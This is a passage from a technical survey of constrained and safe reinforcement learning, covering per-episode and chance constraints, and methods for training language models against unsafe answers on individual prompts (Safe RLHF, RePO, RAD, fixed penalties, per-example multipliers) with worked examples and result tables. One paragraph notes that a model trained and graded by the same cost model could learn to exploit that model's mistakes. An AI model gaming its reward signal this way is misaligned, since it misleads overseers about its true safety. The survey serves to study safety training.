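| Stradi and colleagues | √K, ordinary sum | √K | costs from a fixed distribution |

The table omits constants, logarithms and the size of the environment. These results all assume finitely many states and actions, so that the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. They do not directly cover a robot with a camera or a large neural network.

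### Staying within the limit in every episode

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot avoid every violation, because it may have to try an action to find out that the action is unsafe. To stay within the limit from the first episode, the agent needs to start with a safe policy.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, assume such a baseline policy, with known upper bounds on its expected costs. In each episode, the agent picks at random between the baseline and a new policy it wants to try. Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs at most 6, and the agent's cautious estimate for the new policy is 12. The agent then runs the baseline with probability

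(12 − 10) / (12 − 6) = 1/3.

The expected cost is at most 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 12 = 10, so the episode meets its limit. As the agent learns more, its estimates become less cautious and it needs the baseline less often.

With high probability, every episode satisfies the constraint, so the sum of positive parts is zero. But the average includes the random choice of policy, just as it included the driver's coin flip. In two episodes out of three, the agent runs a policy whose expected cost may be 12.

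Regret is also higher when the baseline satisfies the constraint by only a small margin. If that margin is d, an existing method has regret of order √K/d. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches safely for a policy whose margin is at least half of the largest possible margin ρ, and then uses that policy as the baseline. This reduces the regret to order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ). With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 1, the regret is 100,000 for the existing method and 1,100 for the new one, again ignoring constants. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence on K, d and ρ, except by logarithmic factors.

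### Averaging over tasks

Meta reinforcement learning adds an average over tasks. Khattar and colleagues average the violation over T tasks without setting negative values to zero, so tasks below their limits offset tasks above them. If nine tasks end 1 below their limits and one ends 8 above, the average violation is −0.1.

Their method chooses the starting policy and learning rate for each task. Within the task, the agent improves its reward while it meets the constraints, and reduces a violated constraint when it does not. If the agent gets exact information about each finished task, the average violation is at most of the order

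(1/√M) · √(log T / T + D²),

where M is the number of learning steps per task and D measures how far apart the best policies for the tasks are. More tasks help until the first term under the root is small. After that, only more similar tasks or more steps per task help.

The proof gives a stronger result than the definition requires. It bounds each task's violation by a quantity that is never negative, then averages these bounds. The same bound therefore holds for the average of the positive parts, where slack in easy tasks cannot offset violations in others. Violations can still be diluted, since one bad task in a thousand barely changes the average. The bound also covers only the agent's final policy in each task, not the policies it tries along the way.

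The 2026 method of Ni and Kamgarpour requires every policy that the agent tries on the new task to meet the constraint. It allows violations only during preparation in a simulator, where the agent collects enough sample tasks that nearly any new task will closely resemble one of them. The agent learns a nearly optimal policy for each sample task and one cautious policy that meets the constraint with some slack in all of them.

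On the real task, the agent starts with the cautious policy. It then picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward and runs it with a small probability, using the cautious policy the rest of the time. The cautious policy's slack determines this probability, so that the mixture would meet the constraint even if the stored policy were as unsafe as possible. With a slack of 1 and γ = 0.9, the probability is about 5 percent. The agent compares the rewards and costs it observes with those the simulator predicted. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the agent discards the stored policy and picks another. Otherwise, it raises the probability, which approaches 1 exponentially fast.

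The method needs a policy that is safe in every possible task, and the real task must come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Ni and Kamgarpour leave the case where the distributions differ to future work. The number of real-world trials grows with the number of sample tasks needed to cover the distribution, and halving the cautious policy's slack at least quadruples the number of trials. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. When tasks vary widely in many respects, covering the distribution takes so many sample tasks that preparing in the simulator helps little.

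In their experiment, an agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid where some moves go in a random direction. Entering an unsafe cell costs 10, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 1.5. All the methods they compared stayed within this limit on ten test tasks, and theirs had about half the regret of the next best. But entering an unsafe cell ten steps into a run costs about 3.5 after discounting, more than twice the limit. If there were no other costs, a policy that did this in 40 percent of its runs would still meet the limit.

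### Limiting the cost of a whole run

To control how often single runs exceed the limit, a designer can put a chance constraint on the total cost of a run:

P(total cost > b) ≤ δ.

This is harder to work with than a limit on the expected cost, because visit frequencies no longer determine whether an agent stays within the limit. Suppose an episode has two steps, the risky action costs 1, and the limit b is 1. One agent flips a coin at the start and takes the risky action at both steps or at neither. Another takes it exactly once, at a step chosen by a coin flip. At each step, both agents take the risky action with probability 1/2, so both have an expected cost of 1. But the first agent exceeds the limit in half of its episodes, and the second never does.

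The second agent has to remember what it has spent. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) therefore lets the policy depend on the remaining budget and computes the probability of overspending backward from the last step. Suppose each step has a 10 percent chance of costing 1 and otherwise costs nothing.

| Steps left | Probability of overspending with a budget of 1 | With a budget of 0 |
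|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028 | 0.271 |

Each entry uses only the row above it. When the agent does not know the true probabilities, it uses the worst ones consistent with its data, and it rounds budgets down and costs up. With high probability, the computed risk is at least as high as the true risk. The agent can check any policy this way with the same data, so it does not need a new test for each candidate.

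Lu and Yi show that the number of samples needed for each pair of state and action is of the order

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²).

Here ε is the acceptable loss of reward, and ρ is the margin in probability by which the comparison policy meets the constraint. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound. If δ is 1 percent and the comparison policy overspends in 0.9 percent of runs, ρ is 0.001. For γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 10 million. The result also assumes that each action can lead to only a few next states, that the agent can sample any state and action at will, and that a solver can find the best policy that passes the check. They do not claim that such a solver would be fast.

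### When to limit each step

A limit on the total across steps works for damage that accumulates, such as wear on a machine. If one step can do all the damage, as in a collision, the designer should limit the damage at each step. Some systems, such as anesthesia controllers, need both limits, because the total dose has to be limited and a single excessive dose can also be fatal.

Limiting the cost of each step can also guarantee a limit on the total, but it is usually very restrictive. To keep the total to at most 25 over 1,000 steps, the limit would have to be 0.025 per step, which rules out an occasional cost of 1 even if it would do no harm.

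A limit on each step also requires looking ahead. A car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour ten meters from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) therefore trains an agent to estimate the probability that it will never enter an unsafe state. The estimate is zero if the current state is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of the estimates for the possible next states. For the car, it would already be zero ten meters from the wall.

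The estimate also depends on the agent's belief about its task. A robot may be able to stop in time on a dry floor but not on a wet one, so the same position and speed can be safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues have the agent update its belief as it observes the effects of its actions, and compute the probability of staying safe under that belief.

To make training stable, some methods replace "never violate the constraint" with "don't violate it before a random stopping time". With a discount factor of 0.99, an episode lasts about 100 steps on average. This can make a long-running system look much safer than it is. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of a violation, the discounted estimate of the probability of avoiding one is about 91 percent, although an agent that runs forever will certainly violate the constraint eventually. The designer should therefore choose a discount factor that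 makes the average episode at least as long as the period of use.

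## Training a language model against violations on individual prompts

A language model answering a prompt is much like an agent in a short episode. Each token is a step, and the cost model scores the whole answer after the last token. Slack on some prompts can therefore offset violations on others, as it did across episodes.

### Safe RLHF

The methods below all start from Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on separate comparisons of helpfulness, alongside the cost model described earlier. Crowdworkers agreed on 69 percent of helpfulness judgments and 67 percent of safety judgments, but on only 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

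Training adjusts a single multiplier to keep the average cost within its limit. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Helpfulness suffered with the largest weights and safety with the smallest, while the weights in between improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did.

Training started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and ran for three rounds, with new adversarial prompts added from the second round on. The share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Training under an expected constraint can therefore remove most violations, although the constraint does not require this.

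### Passing on average with nearly half the answers unsafe

Peng and colleagues give a two-prompt example of the "safety compensation" mentioned earlier. A model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10, and its answer to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the expected constraint and the multiplier shrinks, even though the second answer is unsafe.

To see whether this happens in training, they selected three sets of prompts for Alpaca-7B. Before training, the model's average cost was above zero on the first set, close to zero on the second, and below zero on the third, although nearly half of its answers on the third set were unsafe. They trained the model on each set with Safe RLHF and with their own method, using five random seeds.

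On the set where the model already passed, Safe RLHF did little to make it safer. At the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with only a few under the new method.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

The new method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with its positive part, [C]+. The requirement E[[C]+] = 0 is equivalent to the per-instance constraint, but it is still an average over sampled answers, so it can be used in reinforcement learning.

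Each training step works as follows:

1. **Sample and score.** The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each answer.
2. **Split the batch.** Answers with C ≤ 0 go into a safe group and the rest into an unsafe group.
3. **Update the model.** Safe answers contribute only a reward term. Unsafe answers contribute (reward term − λ · cost term)/(1 + λ).
4. **Raise the penalty weight.** The new λ is λ + α · (average of [C]+ over the batch), up to a maximum. Here α is a step size.

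In the running example, the ninety answers at −2 would affect training only through their helpfulness, so making them even more cautious would bring no benefit. The cost penalty would apply only to the ten violations. Their costs, averaged over the whole batch, come to 0.67, so with α = 0.1, λ would rise by 0.067 in one step. An ordinary multiplier with the same step size would fall by 0.113, because the average cost of all the answers is −1.13.

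Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the two groups on a similar scale. It also makes helpfulness count for less in unsafe answers as λ grows. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight. At λ = 15, the maximum in the Alpaca experiments, reward has a weight of 1/16.

Peng and colleagues split the batch by each answer's actual cost because the underlying algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses the difference between that cost and the cost predicted by a second network, the critic. An answer can have a lower cost than predicted and still be unsafe, so taking the positive part of this difference would not identify the violations.

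The split still only approximates penalizing [C]+. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 10 and the model gives an answer with a cost of 5. The answer goes into the unsafe group, but the cost term makes it more likely because its cost is lower than predicted. This can help the model move gradually from very harmful answers to safe ones, but for a while it reinforces an unsafe answer.

### Why the weight only grows

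Multiplier methods usually rely on strong duality, which means the best value under the constraint equals the best value the Lagrangian can reach with a suitable multiplier. The usual proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly. For the expected constraint, a policy with an average cost below zero is enough.

No policy can make E[[C]+] less than 0, because [C]+ is never negative. Slater's condition requires a policy that satisfies the constraint strictly, so it fails here, and there may be no finite weight at which training converges to a policy without violations.

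The earlier problem of minimizing (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x shows how this can happen. With x uniform between 0 and 1, the average violation is θ²/2, so training with a penalty minimizes

(θ − 1)² + λθ²/2.

The minimum is at θ = 2/(2 + λ). At λ = 18, θ is 0.1 and 10 percent of inputs are over the limit. At λ = 198, θ is 0.01 and 1 percent are over it. No finite λ brings θ to zero. When the problem limited only the average, λ = 1 was enough.

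Peng and colleagues therefore treat λ as a growing penalty weight instead of a multiplier that should settle at the right value. In their proof, an opponent picks λ after seeing the policy. If the policy has any violation, the opponent can make the penalty arbitrarily large, so only a policy without violations can be optimal. The penalty for such a policy is zero at any λ, so λ doesn't need to be lowered again.

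In practice λ has a maximum, so training ends up with a fixed penalty on the average violation, and some violations can remain worthwhile if they bring enough reward. Capping the multipliers in *Everywhere Learning* has the same limitation.

The positive part also changes which safe answers the model prefers. Du and colleagues give a formula for the best policy at a fixed λ:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y))/β),

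where π_ref is the original model and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from it. Suppose λ/β is 0.5 and two answers have equal rewards and equal probabilities under the original model. If one has a cost of −2 and the other −10, the policy chooses the second about 55 times as often, because e⁴ ≈ 55. With [c]+ in place of c, it chooses them equally often. Rectified training therefore gives the model no reason to replace a safe, useful answer with an even more cautious refusal.

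### Results for Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Llama3.2-3B, which they had first tuned to follow instructions. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on preference comparisons, with separate stages for safety and helpfulness.

| Model and method | Change in reward | Mean cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
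|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Alpaca, the mean costs of Safe RLHF and RePO are close, and both are far below zero. But 9.42 percent of Safe RLHF's answers are unsafe, compared with 3.92 percent of RePO's. Safe RLHF's mean cost of −12.50 is so far below zero that each of its violations could have been about 130 units larger without breaking the expected constraint.

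RePO also kept more helpfulness than Safe RLHF on both models, which is consistent with the formula above. SACPO gained the most reward on Llama, but its average cost stayed above zero, so it violated even the expected constraint.

The two safety columns use different prompts, which explains part of the gap between them. The cost model scored answers to test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the data set that also supplied the training prompts. GPT-4 (in fact GPT-4o) scored answers to 100 of those test prompts and to 418 prompts from other sources. For the Alpaca-based models, it rated 94 percent of RePO's answers to the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts safe, compared with 81 percent of Safe RLHF's. On prompts about physical safety, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour, it rated only 49 percent of RePO's answers safe, compared with 22 percent of Safe RLHF's.

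The cost model that supplied the training signal also graded the results, so the language model could have learned to exploit its mistakes. The GPT-4 ratings on familiar prompts make this less worrying, but the ratings on other prompts show that the improvement carried over only partly. Dai and colleagues' first-round cost model misclassified 4.4 percent of the labeled answers they tested it on. The remaining violation rate of 3.92 percent is close to that error rate, so even a score of 100 percent from this cost model would not establish that every answer was safe.

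Differences in training make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the positive part. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF and SACPO results come from models that other researchers had released. For Llama, Peng and colleagues trained all the models themselves but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO as for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 compared those two Llama models on the familiar prompts and chose each 42 percent of the time. The experiment on the three sets of prompts is better evidence that safety compensation matters.

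Both models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. The tests used one answer per prompt, so they do not show how often the model would give an unsafe answer if someone repeated the prompt.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

A designer can also require a model's costs to improve on those of a reference model. Chittepu and colleagues do this with stochastic dominance in Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). A new model's costs are stochastically smaller if, for every threshold t, they are no more likely to exceed t than the reference model's costs are. Equivalently, when equally many answers from each model are sorted by cost, the new model's cost is no higher at any position.

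This ideal condition would prevent improvements in mild cases from offsetting a worse tail. But it is hard to train for, so RAD uses a relaxed version. If Q(q) is the cost at position q in the sorted list, with q running from 0 to 1, the constraint is

the average over q of [Q_reference(q) − Q_new(q)]+ ≥ κ.

The formula requires the improvements to total at least κ. Taking the positive part drops the positions where the new model is worse, so a worse tail does not lower the total.

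Suppose the reference model gives 90 answers with a cost of 0 and 10 with a cost of 5, and the new model is the one in the running example.

| Position in the sorted list | Reference | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 lowest | 0 | −2 | 2 better |
| Next 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 better |
| Highest | 5 | 40 | 35 worse |

The improvements add up to 198, or 1.98 per answer. With κ = 1.5, the new model meets the constraint even though the cost of its worst answer rose from 5 to 40. Its costs are not stochastically smaller.

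RAD can also weight the positions differently. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, while weighting only the worst tenth corresponds to CVaR. But even with the CVaR weights, a model can pass when its CVaR gets worse. In the example, the improvements within the worst tenth average 1.8, so the new model would still pass at κ = 1.5, although its CVaR rises from 5 to 6.7.

Chittepu and colleagues state the missing condition in their theorem. The weighted risk falls by at least κ if the new model is not worse at any position. If it is worse at some positions, the guaranteed reduction shrinks by the weighted amount of worsening. They report that this amount typically approaches zero near the end of training, but their result tables show only the net difference between improvement and worsening, so readers cannot check the claim directly.

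During training, RAD estimates the positions from sampled answers and uses optimal transport, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A small smoothing term makes the result differentiable, and the gradient shows how changing each answer's probability would affect the comparison. A multiplier enforces the constraint. RAD does not need critic networks and ran on two graphics processors, while Safe RLHF needed four.

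They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds for each choice of weights. Since the reference model's average cost was about zero, they set κ = 10 for RAD and an average cost limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. The cost model judged the following shares of answers safe:

| Method | Safe answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 0 points |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 0 points |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 5 points |
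| RAD, one position (value at risk) | 88% | 10 points |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 0 points |

Four other sets of weights, all rising toward the worst answers, gave 94 to 96 percent. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently gave more safe answers than the baselines, but two of the seven versions did not beat Safe RLHF. One of those two used equal weights, so the advantage seems to come from emphasizing the worst answers rather than from comparing whole distributions.

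The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, although it gave more safe answers and had a lower cost in the worst tenth. Choosing between them by average cost would have favored Safe RLHF, which had more violations. By the reward model's scores, the CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, while three of the other tail-weighted versions were about as helpful.

GPT-4o-mini compared the models' answers to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training. It rated the answers of one of the tail-weighted versions better than Safe RLHF's on 30 percent of prompts and worse on 21 percent, with ties on the rest. For the CVaR version, the figures were 29 and 25 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. These results suggest a modest benefit on unfamiliar prompts.

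RAD compares sorted costs, so it does not track individual prompts. If training fixed ten unsafe answers and made ten previously safe ones equally bad, the distribution of costs would stay the same. Liu and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the possible answers to each prompt.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. Their objective is

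E[r(x, y)] − λ · [E[c(x, y)] − d]+,

where d is the cost limit. Dai and colleagues' fixed weights kept rewarding lower costs after the model had met the limit. Here the penalty disappears once the average reaches d, and λ does not need to change during training.

The positive part is applied after averaging, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. The two-prompt model with costs of −10 and 5 would receive no penalty at d = 0, and neither would the running example. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety on average. They argue that constraining every answer would make training focus on the largest violation and become brittle.

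In practice they average over each training batch, which can limit how much safe answers offset unsafe ones. Their settings use four prompts per device. In the running example, a batch with the violation of 40 and three answers at −2 averages 8.5, which would trigger the penalty, but a batch with one violation of 3 and three answers at −2 averages −0.75, which would not. Smaller batches leave less room for offsetting, and with a batch of one the penalty would apply to every unsafe answer.

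They prove that if every reward lies between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. Without that assumption, the same argument needs a λ of 2R/ε. If rewards lay between 0 and 10, their λ of 20 would guarantee an excess of at most 0.5, which is weak because their costs run from 0 to 1.

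A fixed penalty can work much better than this bound suggests, as it did in the small problem with an average limit. But choosing λ still involves a compromise. At λ = 30, all the answers in one of the paper's tests met the limit, though many were much less helpful.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with one that estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe and learns from 2,500 labeled examples instead of comparisons. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained models with every combination and had people judge the answers. JailbreakBench is an external set of 200 adversarial prompts.

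| Cost model | Training method | Safe, their prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed penalty | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New | multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New | fixed penalty | 93.6% | 91.5% |

On both sets of prompts, changing only the cost model helped more than changing only the penalty, and changing both helped more than the sum of the separate effects. One possible reason is that the new costs cannot go below zero. With a limit of 0.5, a safe answer can have at most 0.5 units of slack, whereas the slack from a Safe RLHF score has no upper bound. The limit is still loose, because a model whose answers had a cost of 1 half the time and 0 the other half would meet it.

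An accurate cost model matters more when each answer has to pass, for the same reason that correct labels do. In one test by Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF cost model marked 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe. Dai and colleagues had reported that their cost models classified 85 to 96 percent of answers correctly, so the two papers' findings conflict on how common such errors are.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the false alarms occur because comparisons outnumber labels in training, so a safe answer can get a positive score just for being less safe than another. This happens in their example with five answers. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues describe, every comparison comes with safety labels for both answers. If we redo the calculation with one label per comparison, the safe answer's score is −0.45 instead of 0.1 and the cost model classifies it as safe, so something else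 probably caused most of the errors.

After training, the fixed-penalty method applies the positive part to individual answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest r − λ[c − d]+. Reducing an answer's cost further below the limit d does not raise its score, and an answer to another prompt cannot offset a violation. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the selected answers safe, compared with 49 when the candidates came from a Safe RLHF model. This selection cannot help if all ten candidates are unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also trades off reward and cost when the model is used, without changing its weights.

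### What each method controls

The four methods treat the hundred scores in the running example differently. For RAD, the reference is the invented model above, with κ = 1.5.

| Method | Quantity it controls | Value | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | average cost | −1.13 | multiplier shrinks |
| Fixed penalty | positive part of the average cost | 0 | no penalty |
| RAD, equal weights | improvement over the reference | 1.98 | multiplier shrinks |
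| RePO | average violation | 0.67 | penalty weight grows |

Only RePO would keep penalizing the ten violations. It is the most direct choice for a designer who doesn't want slack on some answers to offset violations on others, provided that the cost model is reliable for individual answers. Dilution can still hide severe but rare violations. RePO also applies the same weight to all unsafe answers, whereas a separate multiplier for each example could increase the penalty where violations persist.

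RAD with weights on the tail suits a designer who has an acceptable reference model and wants to reduce the worst costs. The designer should measure any worsening separately, because the constraint does not account for it. The fixed penalty is simpler to run than a changing multiplier, but it controls the same average as Safe RLHF. Neither method replaces high-confidence tests of the trained model on new data.

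Readers cannot rank the three newer methods by their published percentages, because the score for Safe RLHF varied widely between experiments. It was 90.58 percent in the Alpaca experiments by Peng and colleagues, 93 percent in experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, and 64 percent in experiments by Pandit and colleagues, who used harder prompts and human judges. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to train all of them from the same model with the same cost model, and then have people judge several answers to each prompt.

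## Training with a separate weight for each example

Boero and colleagues call training under per-instance constraints "everywhere learning". Their method gives each training example its own multiplier, a penalty weight that grows for as long as the model breaks the limit on that example. Rectified Policy Optimization cannot raise its penalty weight for only the few prompts on which a model keeps failing.

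### One multiplier for each inequality

An average constraint is a single inequality, so it has one multiplier, while a per-instance constraint on N training examples has N of each. Its term in the Lagrangian is

(λ_1 · g_1 + … + λ_N · g_N)/N.

Boero and colleagues interpret these multipliers as a reweighting of the data. An example's multiplier is its influence on the best achievable objective, divided by how often such examples occur. Suppose doctors' questions and patients' questions restrict a medical assistant equally, but 90 percent of the questions come from doctors. Each patient's question then needs nine times the multiplier of a doctor's question. With a single multiplier, the doctors' questions would have nine times as much total weight as the patients' questions.

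### The training loop

Training alternates between the model and the multipliers, which usually start at zero. For each batch of examples:

1. **Score the batch.** Run the model and compute the loss and the constraint function g_i for each example.
2. **Update the model.** Take a gradient step that lowers the average of loss + λ_i · g_i.
3. **Update the multipliers.** Change each λ_i in the batch to λ_i + η · g_i, or to zero if the result is negative. Here η is a step size.

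In the running example with η = 0.1, the first pass leaves the multipliers for the ninety harmless answers at 0, raises those for the nine small violations to 0.3, and raises the one for the worst answer to 4. If one of the nine answers then improves to −2, its multiplier falls to 0.1 on the second pass and to 0 on the third. A single multiplier for the average would stay at 0 throughout.

The standard method that Elenter and colleagues describe minimizes the whole Lagrangian before each change to the multipliers. This would be too slow for a language model, so Hounie and colleagues take only one gradient step before each change. The updates to the model and the multipliers use the same run of the model, so separate multipliers add almost no computation. On a task of ranking search results, a pass through the data took about 910 seconds with separate multipliers and 939 with a single one,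 a difference well within the variation between passes.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Gradient descent looks for a low point of the Lagrangian, but the best model that meets the constraint may not be a low point for any multiplier. This can happen when the problem is not convex, as is usual with neural networks. Suppose we want to minimize 1 − θ² for θ between 0 and 1, subject to θ ≤ 0.5. The best choice is θ = 0.5, with an objective of 0.75. The ordinary Lagrangian is

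1 − θ² + λ(θ − 0.5).

At λ = 1, it equals 0.5 at both θ = 0 and θ = 1, and 0.75 at θ = 0.5, so it is highest at the right answer, θ = 0.5. A smaller λ favors θ = 1 and a larger one favors θ = 0. Training would therefore alternate between these two values, as the agent did between a cautious and a risky policy.

Hounie and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces λ · g for each example with

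α · [g + λ/(2α)]+² − λ²/(4α),

where α is a fixed positive number. With λ = 1 and α = 2, the whole expression becomes 1 − θ² + 2[θ − 0.25]+² − 0.125. Its lowest point is now θ = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. The squared term curves upward more strongly than the objective curves downward, which in this problem is true for any α above 1.

The slope of the new term shows how much each example counts in a training step. Its weight is

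[λ + 2α · g]+.

The multiplier λ reflects past violations, and 2α · g changes immediately with the current one. If all the multipliers are zero, the weights are proportional to the violations, the same proportions that produce the 2-norm. An example with enough slack has zero weight.

The multipliers also remove the small violation that a squared penalty alone leaves. In the earlier problem of minimizing (θ − 1)² with θ ≤ 0.5, a squared penalty of weight α = 9 gave θ = 0.55. If we keep α = 9 and add 18 times the violation to λ after each solution, λ rises to 0.9 and θ falls to 0.505. The next update gives λ = 0.99 and θ = 0.5005. The excess over 0.5 shrinks tenfold each time because λ provides more of the downward push on θ, leaving less for the penalty to provide.

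### What to do about outliers

When a constraint must hold strictly on every example, one wrong label can determine the result. Relaxing the constraint gives each example an allowance u ≥ 0, so that the constraint becomes g ≤ u, and adds a penalty on the allowances to the objective. The choice of penalty determines how the multipliers behave.

Boero and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which charges γ · u for an allowance of u. The terms for one example are then

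γ · u + λ(g − u) = λ · g + (γ − λ)u.

If λ is below γ, an allowance of zero gives the lowest total, so the relaxation changes nothing. If λ were above γ, increasing the allowance would lower the total without limit. The multipliers are chosen to make the minimum total as high as possible, so none of them can exceed γ. Training can therefore ignore the allowances and clip the multipliers, resetting any λ above γ to γ after each update.

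Hounie and colleagues charge β · u² instead, a squared L2 penalty. The cheapest allowance is then u = λ/(2β), which leaves

λ · g − λ²/(4β).

This is a quadratic penalty on the multipliers. It pulls them down, so when the model cannot remove an example's violation, that example's multiplier settles at 2β times the violation instead of growing forever. With the augmented Lagrangian, the penalty is λ²/(4(α + β)). The paper's main proposition and update rule mistakenly include an extra β in the denominator, but its proof has the correct version.

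To compare the two penalties, suppose we minimize (θ − 1)² with 100 limits of the form θ ≤ x. Ninety-nine of the limits are 0.5, and someone entered the last as 0 by mistake. Without relaxation, the mistake forces θ to 0.

| Penalty weight (γ or β) | θ with the L1 penalty | θ with the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.09 |

With the L1 penalty, any cap from 1 to 100 gives θ = 0.5 exactly, which satisfies the 99 correct limits and violates only the mistaken one. At a cap of 10, the mistaken limit's multiplier is 10 and the others are about 0.9. With the squared penalty and β = 10, all 100 examples exceed their limits, 99 of them by 0.04, because squaring makes the penalty for small violations very small.

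A worse mistake makes the difference larger. If the wrong limit is −10 instead of 0, the L1 solution at γ = 10 stays at 0.5 because the cap limits each example's influence. The squared penalty grows with the violation and pulls θ down to 0, so one bad label again determines the result.

Clipping is therefore the better choice when the outliers are probably errors. But a rare, truly dangerous case can also reach the cap, and training will then stop increasing its weight. A designer should read the examples whose multipliers end at the cap before accepting the model.

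### Predicting which workflows will succeed

Boero and colleagues tested everywhere learning on FLORA-Bench, where a network predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding task. The input is the task and a graph showing the agents and the information they pass to each other. The tasks come from two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval.

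The requirement was that the prediction loss stay below a limit on almost every example, while training also minimized its average. With the multipliers capped at 1, the results changed as follows relative to ordinary training:

| Source | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | down 11.2% | up 10.0% |
| MBPP | up 41.1% | down 0.7% |

The large increase in loss on MBPP barely affected accuracy because most of those predictions were already correct. For example, if the probability the network assigned to the right label fell from 95 to 93 percent, the loss would rise by about 40 percent, but the predicted label would stay the same.

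As expected from the reweighting argument, HumanEval examples ended up with larger multipliers than MBPP examples. Without clipping, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5. Some of these predictions could still be wrong, since at a loss of 1.5 the right label has a probability of only 22 percent.

The objective and the constraint use the same loss here, so each example counts 1 + λ times in training. Because λ is capped at 1, no example can count more than twice as much as another, which makes the gain on HumanEval notable. An average constraint could not have produced this gain, because ordinary training already minimizes the average loss, so a limit on that average would either change nothing or be impossible to meet.

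A designer who knew that HumanEval was under-represented could also count its examples twice. Boero and colleagues did not test this simpler remedy, which, unlike separate multipliers, requires knowing which group needs more weight.

### Refusing unsafe requests

Hounie and colleagues applied separate multipliers to three tasks with small language models. The earlier comparison of worst-case results comes from this study. For the refusal task, they started from a Llama-7B model they had tuned on 1,000 long instructions. The objective was to stay close to this model on ordinary instructions.

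The unsafe prompts covered violence, financial crime and theft, and privacy violations. To reduce labeling errors, Hounie and colleagues kept only examples that more than two people had rated unanimously. They took 4,200 from each category and held out 600 in total for testing.

The constraint applies to the log-probability of a standard refusal, divided by its number of tokens. A limit of −0.24 requires a typical probability of about 79 percent per token. At that limit, the model would produce a given ten-token refusal word for word only 9 percent of the time, although it can also refuse in other words.

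GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the starting model, so the starting model has a win rate of 50 percent. The refusal rate is the share of the 600 held-out prompts for which the model's answer began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". A separate cost model judged harmlessness on prompts from another data set.

| Method | Win rate | Refusals | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
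| Starting model | 50.0% | 0% | 29.9% |
| Average constraint, limit −0.28 | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average constraint, limit −0.24 | 41.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Separate multipliers | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

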